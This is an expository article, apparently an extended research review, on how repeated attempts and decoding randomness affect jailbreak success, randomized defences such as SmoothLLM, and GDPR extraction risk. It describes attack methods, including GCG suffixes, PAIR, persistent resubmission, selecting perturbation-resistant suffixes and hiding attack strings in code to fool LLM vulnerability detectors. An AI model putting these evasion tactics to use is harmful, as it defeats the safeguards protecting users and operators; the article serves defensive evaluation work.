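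Harmless requests in the test set can also make the results misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at T = 2. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% with a similar but not identical judge, so much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could come from the number of tries. But they also note that many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the earlier study, the model had granted 31% of the requests on a single try. The 83% is therefore good evidence that repetition raises the measured success rate, but weak evidence about how often repetition produces dangerous answers.

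Attack rankings also depend on the number of tries and on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional-story prompt with a method that rewrites requests, using the open model Vicuna. The rewriting method succeeded 64% of the time with five searches, compared with 32% for the story prompt with one answer. When the rewriting method got only one search and the story prompt got five answers, the rates were 16% and 66%. In their main comparison, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the refusal-phrase check but only 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. Often the model had translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

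### Figures for commercial systems

Some developers report results for repeated attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, breaks down the success of prompt injection by number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The attacker aims to take over the model's task, so these figures are not directly comparable with the jailbreak results.

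A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some of the tests must have been much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

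These are not figures for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more on November 9.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, updated on August 3, 2026, are averages per attempt. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, while an indirect attack hides instructions in outside material.

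An average like this doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, because a few attacks that nearly always work can produce the same average as many that work occasionally.

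## Is it the randomness that makes randomized defences robust?

Image researchers have often added noise to their models to stop attacks, which is not the purpose of decoding randomness. Their experiments come closest to testing whether the noise itself protects the models.

An image classifier is a network that labels pictures. Attackers can usually make it mislabel a picture with pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack.

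### A vote over noisy copies

For pictures, randomized smoothing adds noise to each copy and takes a vote among the resulting labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the ordinary classifier f and the smoothed one g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every pixel. If f gives the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g's answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

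R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each pixel scaled from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A change of that size could alter 100 pixels by about 16 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

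The guarantee covers only the averaged prediction. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it bounds the worst case. With two labels, a change of size d can lower the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) at worst, and the vote stays the same as long as this is above one half. For a change of size 0.5 in the example, it is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 0.61, so g still gives the same answer. But a single noisy run could be wrong 39% of the time, and ten runs would then include at least one wrong answer 99% of the time.

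Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. To certify a picture, they run about 100,000 noisy copies of it through the network, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per picture.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
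|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying larger changes generally takes more noise, which also makes the pictures harder to recognize.

Everyday predictions need far fewer copies. With 100, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. Each prediction still has up to a 0.1% chance of differing from g's true answer. Over 1,000 queries with fresh noise, the chance of at least one such error could reach 63%.

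### Attacks that average over the noise

Many other defences added randomness without a proof of robustness. They looked strong because the usual attack relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker uses them to repeatedly adjust the picture in the direction that raises the error most. If the defence alters the picture or the network at random, each gradient is correct for only one random draw, and the best adjustment may be different on the next draw.

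Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame this with expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for several random draws and follows the average. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average, so the attacker is in effect attacking the defence's average behaviour.

One defence resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0% by averaging over the random choices. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label ten times out of ten, so the result didn't depend on lucky draws. Another defence, which switched off random neurons, also fell to 0% when the attacker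 averaged ten draws per step.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that earlier tests greatly overestimated the robustness of BaRT, a defence that applies many random changes to each picture, because they approximated the gradients poorly.

Drawing on these lessons, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised evaluators in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to average over the randomness and also to attack the defence with its randomness fixed at one value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once it works, evaluators can gradually restore the randomness and check that the attack's success rate starts to fall.

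Evaluators should also state what the attacker knows about the randomness. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh noise as a legitimate secret if its distribution is public. They reject a fixed random vector added to a model's output, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### The nag factor

The attacks above search for a picture that is more likely to fool the classifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture until the classifier gets it wrong. The paper calls the attacker's gain the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking for something their parents have refused.

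Let p be the chance that a random classifier labels a given picture correctly. With fresh noise each time, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N. Now suppose the defender draws the noise once and reuses it for every query. This fixed version always gives the same answer to the same picture, so its accuracy on that picture, q, is either 0 or 1. Because the defender drew the noise at random, q equals p on average, and p^N is never larger than p. Therefore

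average of p^N ≤ average of p = average of q

where the averages run over the pictures and over the choice of fixed noise.

Lucas and colleagues state the inequality for each picture separately, as p^N ≤ q, but this is incorrect because if the fixed noise produces the wrong label for a picture, q is 0 while p^N can be positive. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, each with p = 0.9. The fixed version gets about 900 right and the other 100 or so wrong, however often the attacker asks. The random version also gets about 900 right on the first try, but only about 349 right on all of the first ten tries.

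To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They split the results into groups of n and took each group's majority label as one prediction. Randomized smoothing did worse than the fixed version under repeated queries for every n they tested, including 100, the number Cohen and colleagues used. Lucas and colleagues don't describe altering the pictures first, so the experiment probably measured how often the predicted label changes for ordinary pictures near a boundary between labels. An attacker would try to create such pictures.

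Adding runs to each vote also reduces the nag factor. Suppose there are two labels and one noisy run is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 runs is right about 98% of the time, but the chance that it is right on all of 100 tries is only about 12%. With 1,001 runs per vote, 100 tries would hardly ever produce an error. A defender can therefore either hold the noise fixed or use more runs per vote.

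### What three defences kept with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to break with gradients. They compared random and fixed versions of three defences on CIFAR-10, using the gradient attacks from earlier evaluations.

For randomized smoothing, the two versions had nearly the same robust accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the picture. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from combining the model's outputs on several copies, not from the noise being unpredictable.

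The second defence adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the result to look more like the training data, as scored by an energy-based model. Fixing the noise made almost no difference, whether the defence processed one, two or five noisy copies.

The third, DiffPure, adds noise and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. DiffPure kept 67% robust accuracy with fixed noise, compared with 88% with fresh noise. When it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, it kept 83%, and with three it matched the fresh-noise result. Lucas and colleagues therefore attribute most of the protection to the denoising. But an attacker who knew the three patterns could have optimized against all of them at once. Accuracy may instead have recovered with so few patterns because even a small mismatch between the noise in the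 attack and the noise in the test was enough to disrupt this particular attack.

Smoothing also loses its original certificate if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker can then tailor an image to those particular noisy copies. The gradient attack did no better against known noise, but another attack might.

Fixed noise also makes evaluation easier, since the same picture always gets the same answer. Lucas and colleagues propose testing every point on a grid that covers a small slice of the possible changes, with one to six dimensions. If the grid finds errors that a gradient attack misses, the defence may be hiding weak points instead of removing them. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to disrupt gradients. A gradient attack with ten restarts found 86% of the vulnerable pictures, while the grid found 95%. On an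 undefended model, the gradient attack found all the vulnerable pictures.

### Why DiffPure lost more

The drop from 88% to 67% suggests that fresh noise contributed some of the robustness, and later experiments found larger drops. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker the exact noise used in the test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) used the same noise in the attack and the test. Both papers' fresh-noise figures come from attacks that averaged over the noise.

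| Experiment | Fresh noise | Fixed or known noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 17% |
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 24% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 59% | 30% |

The high figures in the first row probably come from a weaker attack or a tighter limit on pixel changes. The original DiffPure paper reported about 71% on CIFAR-10, and a stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced that to 45.8%.

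The fixed version in the first row may also have kept some randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but in the version that Liu and colleagues tested, every denoising step adds more random noise. That version's accuracy was 47.3% when the attacker knew none of the noise, 45.4% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, 35.3% when the attacker knew only the noise in the denoising steps, and 16.8% when the attacker knew both.

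The denoising provides some protection even without secret noise, since the undefended classifier in Liu and colleagues' test scored 0%. Liu and Wei's explanation is that, with the noise fixed, the diffusion model shrinks the differences between similar pictures to about a quarter of their original size, so the attacker's changes affect the classifier less. Settings that shrank the differences more were also more robust.

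Researchers disagree about how to describe the rest. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, meaning that the weak points remain but are harder to find. When the attacker averages over the noise, the change they find has a similarity of only 0.17 to the best attack on the draw used in the test, where 1 would mean the same direction. Liu and colleagues regard the protection as real. They gave an attacker 128 known noise draws and found that one change aimed at all of them raised the classifier's error much less than a change aimed at a single draw. However, this experiment used a one-step attack on 128 pictures, so a stronger attack might have done better.

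Both descriptions fit an attacker who gets one try and can't learn the noise. If the attacker can resubmit the picture, the 47% average can mislead, just as an average jailbreak success rate can, because it doesn't show whether some pictures are always labelled correctly.

### When the noise is fixed, the attacker can change the picture

The nag-factor inequality assumes that the attacker chooses pictures without regard to the fixed noise. Real attackers can try a picture, see the answer and adjust the picture. Fixed noise helps them because every query gives consistent information, and a picture that succeeds once will succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues note that randomized models are the most common reason attacks without gradients fail, so removing the randomness can make these attacks easier.

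Random small changes to the input may not be enough for an attacker facing fixed noise, though. In Liu and Wei's measurements, changing the noise varied the denoised picture about 170 times as much as changing the input within the attacker's limits. Random input changes would therefore help the attacker much less than fresh noise would, and the attacker would need a guided search.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue for randomness in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proving that, in their setting, some randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, their randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a classifier trained on attacked pictures.

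This is consistent with the nag factor. Suppose one classifier fails only on change A and another only on change B. An attacker who knows which one the defender uses will always succeed. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them for each query, either change succeeds half the time, but at least one of ten tries succeeds 99.9% of the time. Randomness therefore halves the risk from a single attempt but hardly affects the risk from a persistent attacker.

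Researchers also disagree about whether an unlucky draw should count as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must use the averaged prediction, since a random classifier will sometimes make mistakes even without an attack. That is reasonable if the deployed system also averages its predictions, but if it acts on each noisy answer, an attacker needs only one wrong answer to succeed.

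A defence can also average without random noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) replaces fresh noise with a majority vote over draws chosen in advance and proves that this can preserve the original classifier's performance. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) provides a certificate without randomness for changes measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences. So the certificate that Lucas and colleagues lost by fixing the seed depended on the noise scheme they used, and other schemes don't need secrecy.

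### From pictures to prompts

These experiments used image classifiers much smaller than current language models, and their numerical results don't apply to language models. Researchers have since tested the two main ideas separately on language models. Repeated jailbreak attempts are a form of nagging, and SmoothLLM votes over altered copies of a prompt.

Fixing the randomness would probably protect a chatbot less than an image classifier. The attacker in the image experiments could make only tiny pixel changes, but a chatbot user can freely reword the prompt, whether the chatbot uses a fixed seed or greedy decoding. Even adding a space can shift the logits enough for the same random numbers to select a different token.

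## What does a smoothing certificate promise for a language model?

Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images requires no assumptions about the network but covers only small changes, so a similar guarantee for prompts would not cover most jailbreaks. The guarantee for the best-known smoothing defence for language models instead depends on the assumption that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. Under that assumption, it is possible to calculate how often a vote over altered copies of the prompt will stop the attack.

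### How SmoothLLM works

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness in attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix that gets the model to comply. One search takes about 256,000 queries, but randomly changing a small share of the suffix's characters often reduced the attack's success rate to less than a tenth of its original value.

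SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer.
2. In each copy, change q% of the characters at random, by replacing scattered characters, replacing one continuous block or inserting new ones.
3. Run the model on every copy and have a judge label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a vote. The prompt counts as a successful jailbreak only if more than half of the answers do.
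5. Return a random answer from among those that agree with the vote.

SmoothLLM never blocks a prompt. If most of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of them. This makes more sense given that the judge in the GCG tests only looked for refusal phrases. It also counted a helpful answer to an ordinary question as a "jailbreak", and SmoothLLM had to return those answers.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With scattered replacements and at least eight copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2 when 10% of the characters changed.

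However, a perplexity filter, which uses no randomness, did just as well against GCG. It rejects prompts that look too improbable as text, and GCG suffixes look like gibberish. In a comparison on four models, GCG succeeded on an average of 0.5% of requests with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM.

### The original certificate

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. Suppose a prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces M characters in each copy. The chance α that a copy defeats the attack is then the chance that at least k replacements land in the suffix:

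α = Σ C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

The sum runs from i = k to M or m_S, whichever is smaller. The paper also allows for the 1% chance that a random replacement matches the old character. Its printed formula has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), which must be a slip, because it would put α near zero in the example below.

The vote stops the attack if at least half of the N copies defeat it, so the defence succeeds with probability

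Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. This is elementary probability and hard to dispute. The weak point is the assumption that k changes always defeat the attack.

### When altered copies sometimes succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, using the 7-billion-parameter versions. As more characters changed, attack success fell quickly and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with k scattered replacements, the fitted curve is

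success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 4.4% at k = 6 and never falls below 1.3%, so no value of k satisfies the original assumption. Continuous blocks worked less well. Their curve levels off at 4.3%, and it takes 28 changed characters to bring the success rate below 5%.

Their version of the certificate requires only that an attack fail with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more suffix characters have changed. They call such a suffix (k, ε)-unstable. The chance that the attack fails on one copy is then at least (1 − ε) times the old α.

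In the paper's worked case, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character attack suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters in each of ten copies. The case sets k = 6 and ε = 0.05, which means the attack is assumed to succeed at most 5% of the time when at least six suffix characters change. On average, ten of the 24 replacements land in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8%. Each copy therefore defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every copy with fewer than six suffix changes is jailbroken.

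To win the vote, the attack must succeed on at least six of the ten copies. The chance of that is at most 2.1 in 100,000. Under the original assumption (ε = 0), this limit would be about one in 44 million, so allowing a 5% failure rate per copy makes the bound roughly 900 times weaker.

### Submitting the same attack again

The certificate covers one submission. If SmoothLLM draws fresh random changes each time, submissions are independent, so the repeated-tries formula applies. The table shows the worst case the certificate allows in this example for different numbers of copies.

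| Copies per vote | Chance that one submission succeeds | Submissions for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 138 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 512 |
| 10 | 0.0021% | About 33,000 |

With ten copies, the certificate's guarantee is fairly strong even against a persistent attacker, if its assumptions hold. The attacker would need about 33,000 submissions for a 50% chance of success, and an operator could easily notice that many. A GCG search takes more queries, but the attacker can run them on a private copy of an open model.

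But the stated goal in the worked case was only a 95% chance of stopping the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for this, although by their own formula two already give 99.5%. An operator who provided only enough protection to meet the 95% goal could end up with a much weaker defence. If each submission has a 5% chance of success, 14 submissions give the attacker a 51% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 99.4%. This is the nag factor again, and a certificate that gives only the 95% figure omits it.

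### An ε measured on known attacks

ε is defined for a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many. The difference matters because voting helps only if the same suffix works on some copies and fails on others. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives every change SmoothLLM makes and the other 19 survive none. The average success rate per copy is 5%, as in the worked case, but voting can't stop the suffix that always survives. So 5% of suffixes get through on the first submission, about 2,400 times the certified rate. An attacker with 14 different suffixes would have about even odds of getting at least one through.

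The real spread is unknown, but attackers have a reason to look for the exceptions. They can make many suffixes, apply random changes to each on their own machine and keep the ones that survive most often. An ε measured on ordinary GCG suffixes doesn't cover suffixes selected this way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra do say operators must refit the curve for each model and type of attack.

The attacker also chooses the suffix's length. If the suffix takes up only 20 of the 240 characters, the chance that at least six of the 24 replacements land in it is 0.8%, and the certificate for k = 6 guarantees practically nothing. A shorter suffix might stop working after fewer changes, but the operator would have to measure that too.

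### What the judge counts

The certificate guarantees only that the judge will not label the returned answer a jailbreak, so the answer could still be harmful. In the GCG tests on open models, the judge treated an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "Hello!". The list for commercial models also included "creativity" and "self-care". A harmful answer that began with "Hello!" would therefore count as safe. If most copies produced such answers, SmoothLLM would return one of them, and the test would record a successful defence.

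The judge can also err in the other direction. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters, the models often replied that the question was just unrelated words and symbols. Robey and colleagues note that several judges count this reply as a jailbreak, which explains why heavier changes sometimes seemed to make attacks more successful. Some of the 1.3% that remains in the fitted curve could be such errors, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the remainder depends partly on how the judge treats each model's answers.

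### Attacks in ordinary sentences

A harmful request wrapped in a persuasive story still makes sense with a few typos. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, produces such prompts. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. It did much better on GPT-3.5, cutting the rate from 76% to 12%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's as more characters are changed, and levels off higher.

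Those PAIR prompts came from attacks on undefended models. An attacker who knows about the defence can target it directly, and the certificate's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies. Robey and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to SmoothLLM. Because SmoothLLM has no usable gradients, they attacked a stand-in that adds noise to tokens, then used the resulting suffixes against the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. That is some evidence of robustness, but we can infer little from a failed attack on one stand-in about what a better attack could do.

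PAIR needs no gradients, so it can attack the defended model directly. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tested PAIR against three versions of SmoothLLM on Vicuna. It succeeded on 48% to 62% of requests, compared with 76% without a defence. AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks, succeeded on 56% to 78%, compared with 90% without a defence.

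Their own defence, semantic smoothing, rewrites each copy instead of scrambling its characters. The language model corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, or translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats it. Decoding randomness matters here because sampling makes two paraphrases of the same prompt differ. The vote then works as in SmoothLLM. The evidence for this defence is experimental.

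Those experiments suggest that the kind of rewrite matters more than its unpredictability. When each copy got a randomly chosen rewrite, PAIR prompts made for undefended Vicuna succeeded 44% of the time. When every copy got a summary, they succeeded 28% of the time, perhaps because a summary drops the fictional story that misled the model. When a second model paraphrased the prompt once and there was no vote, PAIR succeeded 36% of the time, slightly less than the 40% with a vote over several paraphrases.

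The best results came from a small network that learned which rewrites suit which prompts. It favoured summaries for attacks and spelling corrections for ordinary requests, which made the choice of rewrite less random. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG and PAIR prompts and on requests from one of the benchmarks they used to measure usefulness. They tested it on different prompts, but the results may still overstate how well the method works against new kinds of attack.

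Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. They first change random characters or words in each copy, then apply one of the seven rewrites to restore readable text. If most copies get a compliant answer, the system answers the original, unaltered question, which helps with ordinary requests. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The last column gives accuracy on a test of following instructions, such as writing in lower case.

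| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | PAIR success when aimed at the defence | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 98% | 37.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, random rewrites | 7.4% | 42% | 48% | 25.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, random rewrites | 3.4% | 36% | 40% | 30.5% |
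| Disrupt-and-rectify, learned choice | 0% | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing did better than semantic smoothing in every column, but most of the improvement on PAIR came from the learned choice of rewrites, which both defences can use. It took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 0.7 seconds with one.

SmoothLLM roughly halved the share of instructions that the model followed, because scrambled characters can garble an ordinary request too. Robey and colleagues measured smaller losses on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of the characters were changed in blocks. They also report no loss in instruction following for a variant that answers the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. The variant's reported attack success rates stayed about as low as before, which is puzzling because, as described,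 it would let an attack that the altered copies had defeated reach the model intact.

### What the newer guarantee adds

The guarantee in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper applies to any defence that takes a vote over altered copies. If f is the failure rate the operator will accept, the vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − f, provided that each copy gets a refusal with probability at least

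1/2 + √(ln(1/f) / (2N))

With ten copies and f = 5%, the model must refuse each copy at least 88.7% of the time. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't identify which attacks meet this condition. SmoothLLM's certificate is at least an attempt to derive the refusal rate from the number of changed characters.

The bound is quite loose for only ten copies, although Lin and colleagues describe it as tight. If each copy gets a refusal 88.7% of the time, the exact failure rate is about 0.03%, far below 5%. Even if every copy always got a refusal, so that the defence never failed, the formula couldn't certify a failure rate below 0.67% with ten copies. If a defence really failed that often, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 100 submissions.

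They also try to work out how much text the defence must change, assuming that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share changed. They call the constant of proportionality a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises at all, so this part of the argument is another assumption about attacks.

### Noise inside the model

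Embedding smoothing adds noise to the embeddings of the user's prompt, which are the lists of numbers that the model converts the tokens into. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that uses ten noisy copies. The model picks the most likely next token for each copy and adds the token with the most votes to the answer. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model continues from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. The idea is that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

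More noise gave more protection but made the answers worse. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 50% with light noise, which barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. With heavier noise, the success rate fell to 30%, but the share of instructions followed dropped from 47% to 27.5%. With SmoothLLM, PAIR succeeded 66% of the time, more often than with either noise level, and the model followed only 24% of instructions.

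Hase and colleagues offer no certificate, and their attack prompts came from a public collection of attacks on undefended models. After the vote on the first 20 tokens, the model receives the full attack prompt without noise, so an attack that made it refuse first and comply later might get through.

Embedding smoothing avoids one source of error because it doesn't need a judge. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe conversations, it labeled 36 of 54 failed attacks as jailbreaks. Its input included the prompts as well as the answers, so the harmful requests may have triggered those labels. Either way, a vote that relied on its labels would often have counted refusals as jailbreaks.

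### Smoothing for code vulnerability detectors

Researchers have also tested smoothing outside chatbots. Some companies use language models to scan code for security flaws before adding it to a product. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tried to get 5,000 vulnerable functions past such detectors without removing the flaws. They used GCG to find strings that make a detector classify the code as harmless, then inserted the strings as variable names, comments or code that never runs.

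Their version of smoothing makes five copies of the code, renames up to two randomly chosen identifiers, such as variable names, in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the detector's verdicts. They tested it against attacks that work by renaming identifiers. For each detector, the table shows how many of the flaws it had originally caught went undetected after the attack.

| Detector | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
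|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack strings withstand small random changes, but in many copies the changes probably never touched the string. Suppose a function has ten names and the attack depends on one of them. Renaming two at random removes the attack string from a copy only 20% of the time, and the chance of removing it from at least three of the five copies is about 6%. The vote would therefore rarely stop the attack, even if removing the string always defeated it. Renaming more of the code would remove the string more often, but it could also remove names that help the detector analyze ordinary code.

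A fixed rule that deleted all comments and preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler) reduced the success of attacks hidden in them to zero. It did nothing against attacks that used renamed variables or unreachable code.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether ordinary decoding randomness makes a difference. At temperature 0, 87.0% of the flaws that GPT-4o had caught could escape detection through at least one type of edit. At 0.7, the average over three runs was 85.2%. Some types of edit worked slightly less often at the higher temperature, and others slightly more. The average doesn't show how many flaws escaped in at least one of the three runs.

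## Does it matter to courts and regulators that leakage takes many attempts?

The number of attempts matters under some legal tests and much less under others. It is part of the test under European data protection law, which depends on how likely anyone is to extract personal data from a model. Copyright claims can also depend on whether the model itself contains a copy of a work, and a German court has held that a copy can exist even if it is hard to extract.

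### Can a model itself be personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about a person if someone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. If a trained model contains such information, the people it concerns may have rights over the model itself, such as the right to erasure. Otherwise, they have rights only over what goes into the system and what comes out.

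*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) in July 2024, argues that language models store no personal data. One of its arguments is that the word fragments in a model, such as "Mü" and "ller", and the mathematical relationships between them lack the direct link to a person that EU case law requires. It adds that a model, unlike a database, creates each answer anew instead of looking it up. Neither point depends on how many attempts leakage takes.

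The authority also argues that models usually reproduce training data only under targeted attacks, which require expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results. Such attacks could therefore count as a disproportionate effort, and they might also be illegal in Germany. One 2023 attack cost only $200 for 25 million queries, but the authority objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of data.

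That objection applies more to researchers than to attackers. Researchers need the training data to count how much a model has leaked, but someone who wants one person's phone number can check a number by calling it. The authority still accepts that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's output and tells operators to take measures against extraction.

Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. The law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depends on how likely people are to use that prompt in a given application.

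The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions on how to apply the GDPR, also took a case-by-case approach in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). According to the opinion, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data.

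Both authorities cite the same paragraph of a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Hamburg uses it to exclude methods that take disproportionate effort, while the EDPB uses it to require that the remaining likelihood of leakage be insignificant. Under either reading, an attack that takes little effort per try but rarely succeeds could count as a privacy risk or not, depending on how many tries we assume.

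### Putting numbers on "insignificant"

The EDPB gives no numbers, but (n, p)-discoverable extraction can express the part of its test that concerns queries. Let n be the number of queries that someone is reasonably likely to make, and p the chance of success at which the risk stops being insignificant. The model passes if, for every person and every piece of their data z,

1 − (1 − p_z)^n < p

Here p_z is the chance that one answer reveals z, given the most revealing prompt anyone is reasonably likely to use. When p is small, p_z must be below about p/n. The table shows the limit for p = 1%.

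| Query budget (n) | Example | Limit on p_z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single question | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | A persistent user | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | A simple script | 1 in 1 million |
| 25 million | The $200 attack | 1 in 2.5 billion |

The choice of n affects the limit much more than the choice of p. Raising p from 1% to 5% loosens the limit about fivefold, while the limits in the table differ by a factor of 25 million.

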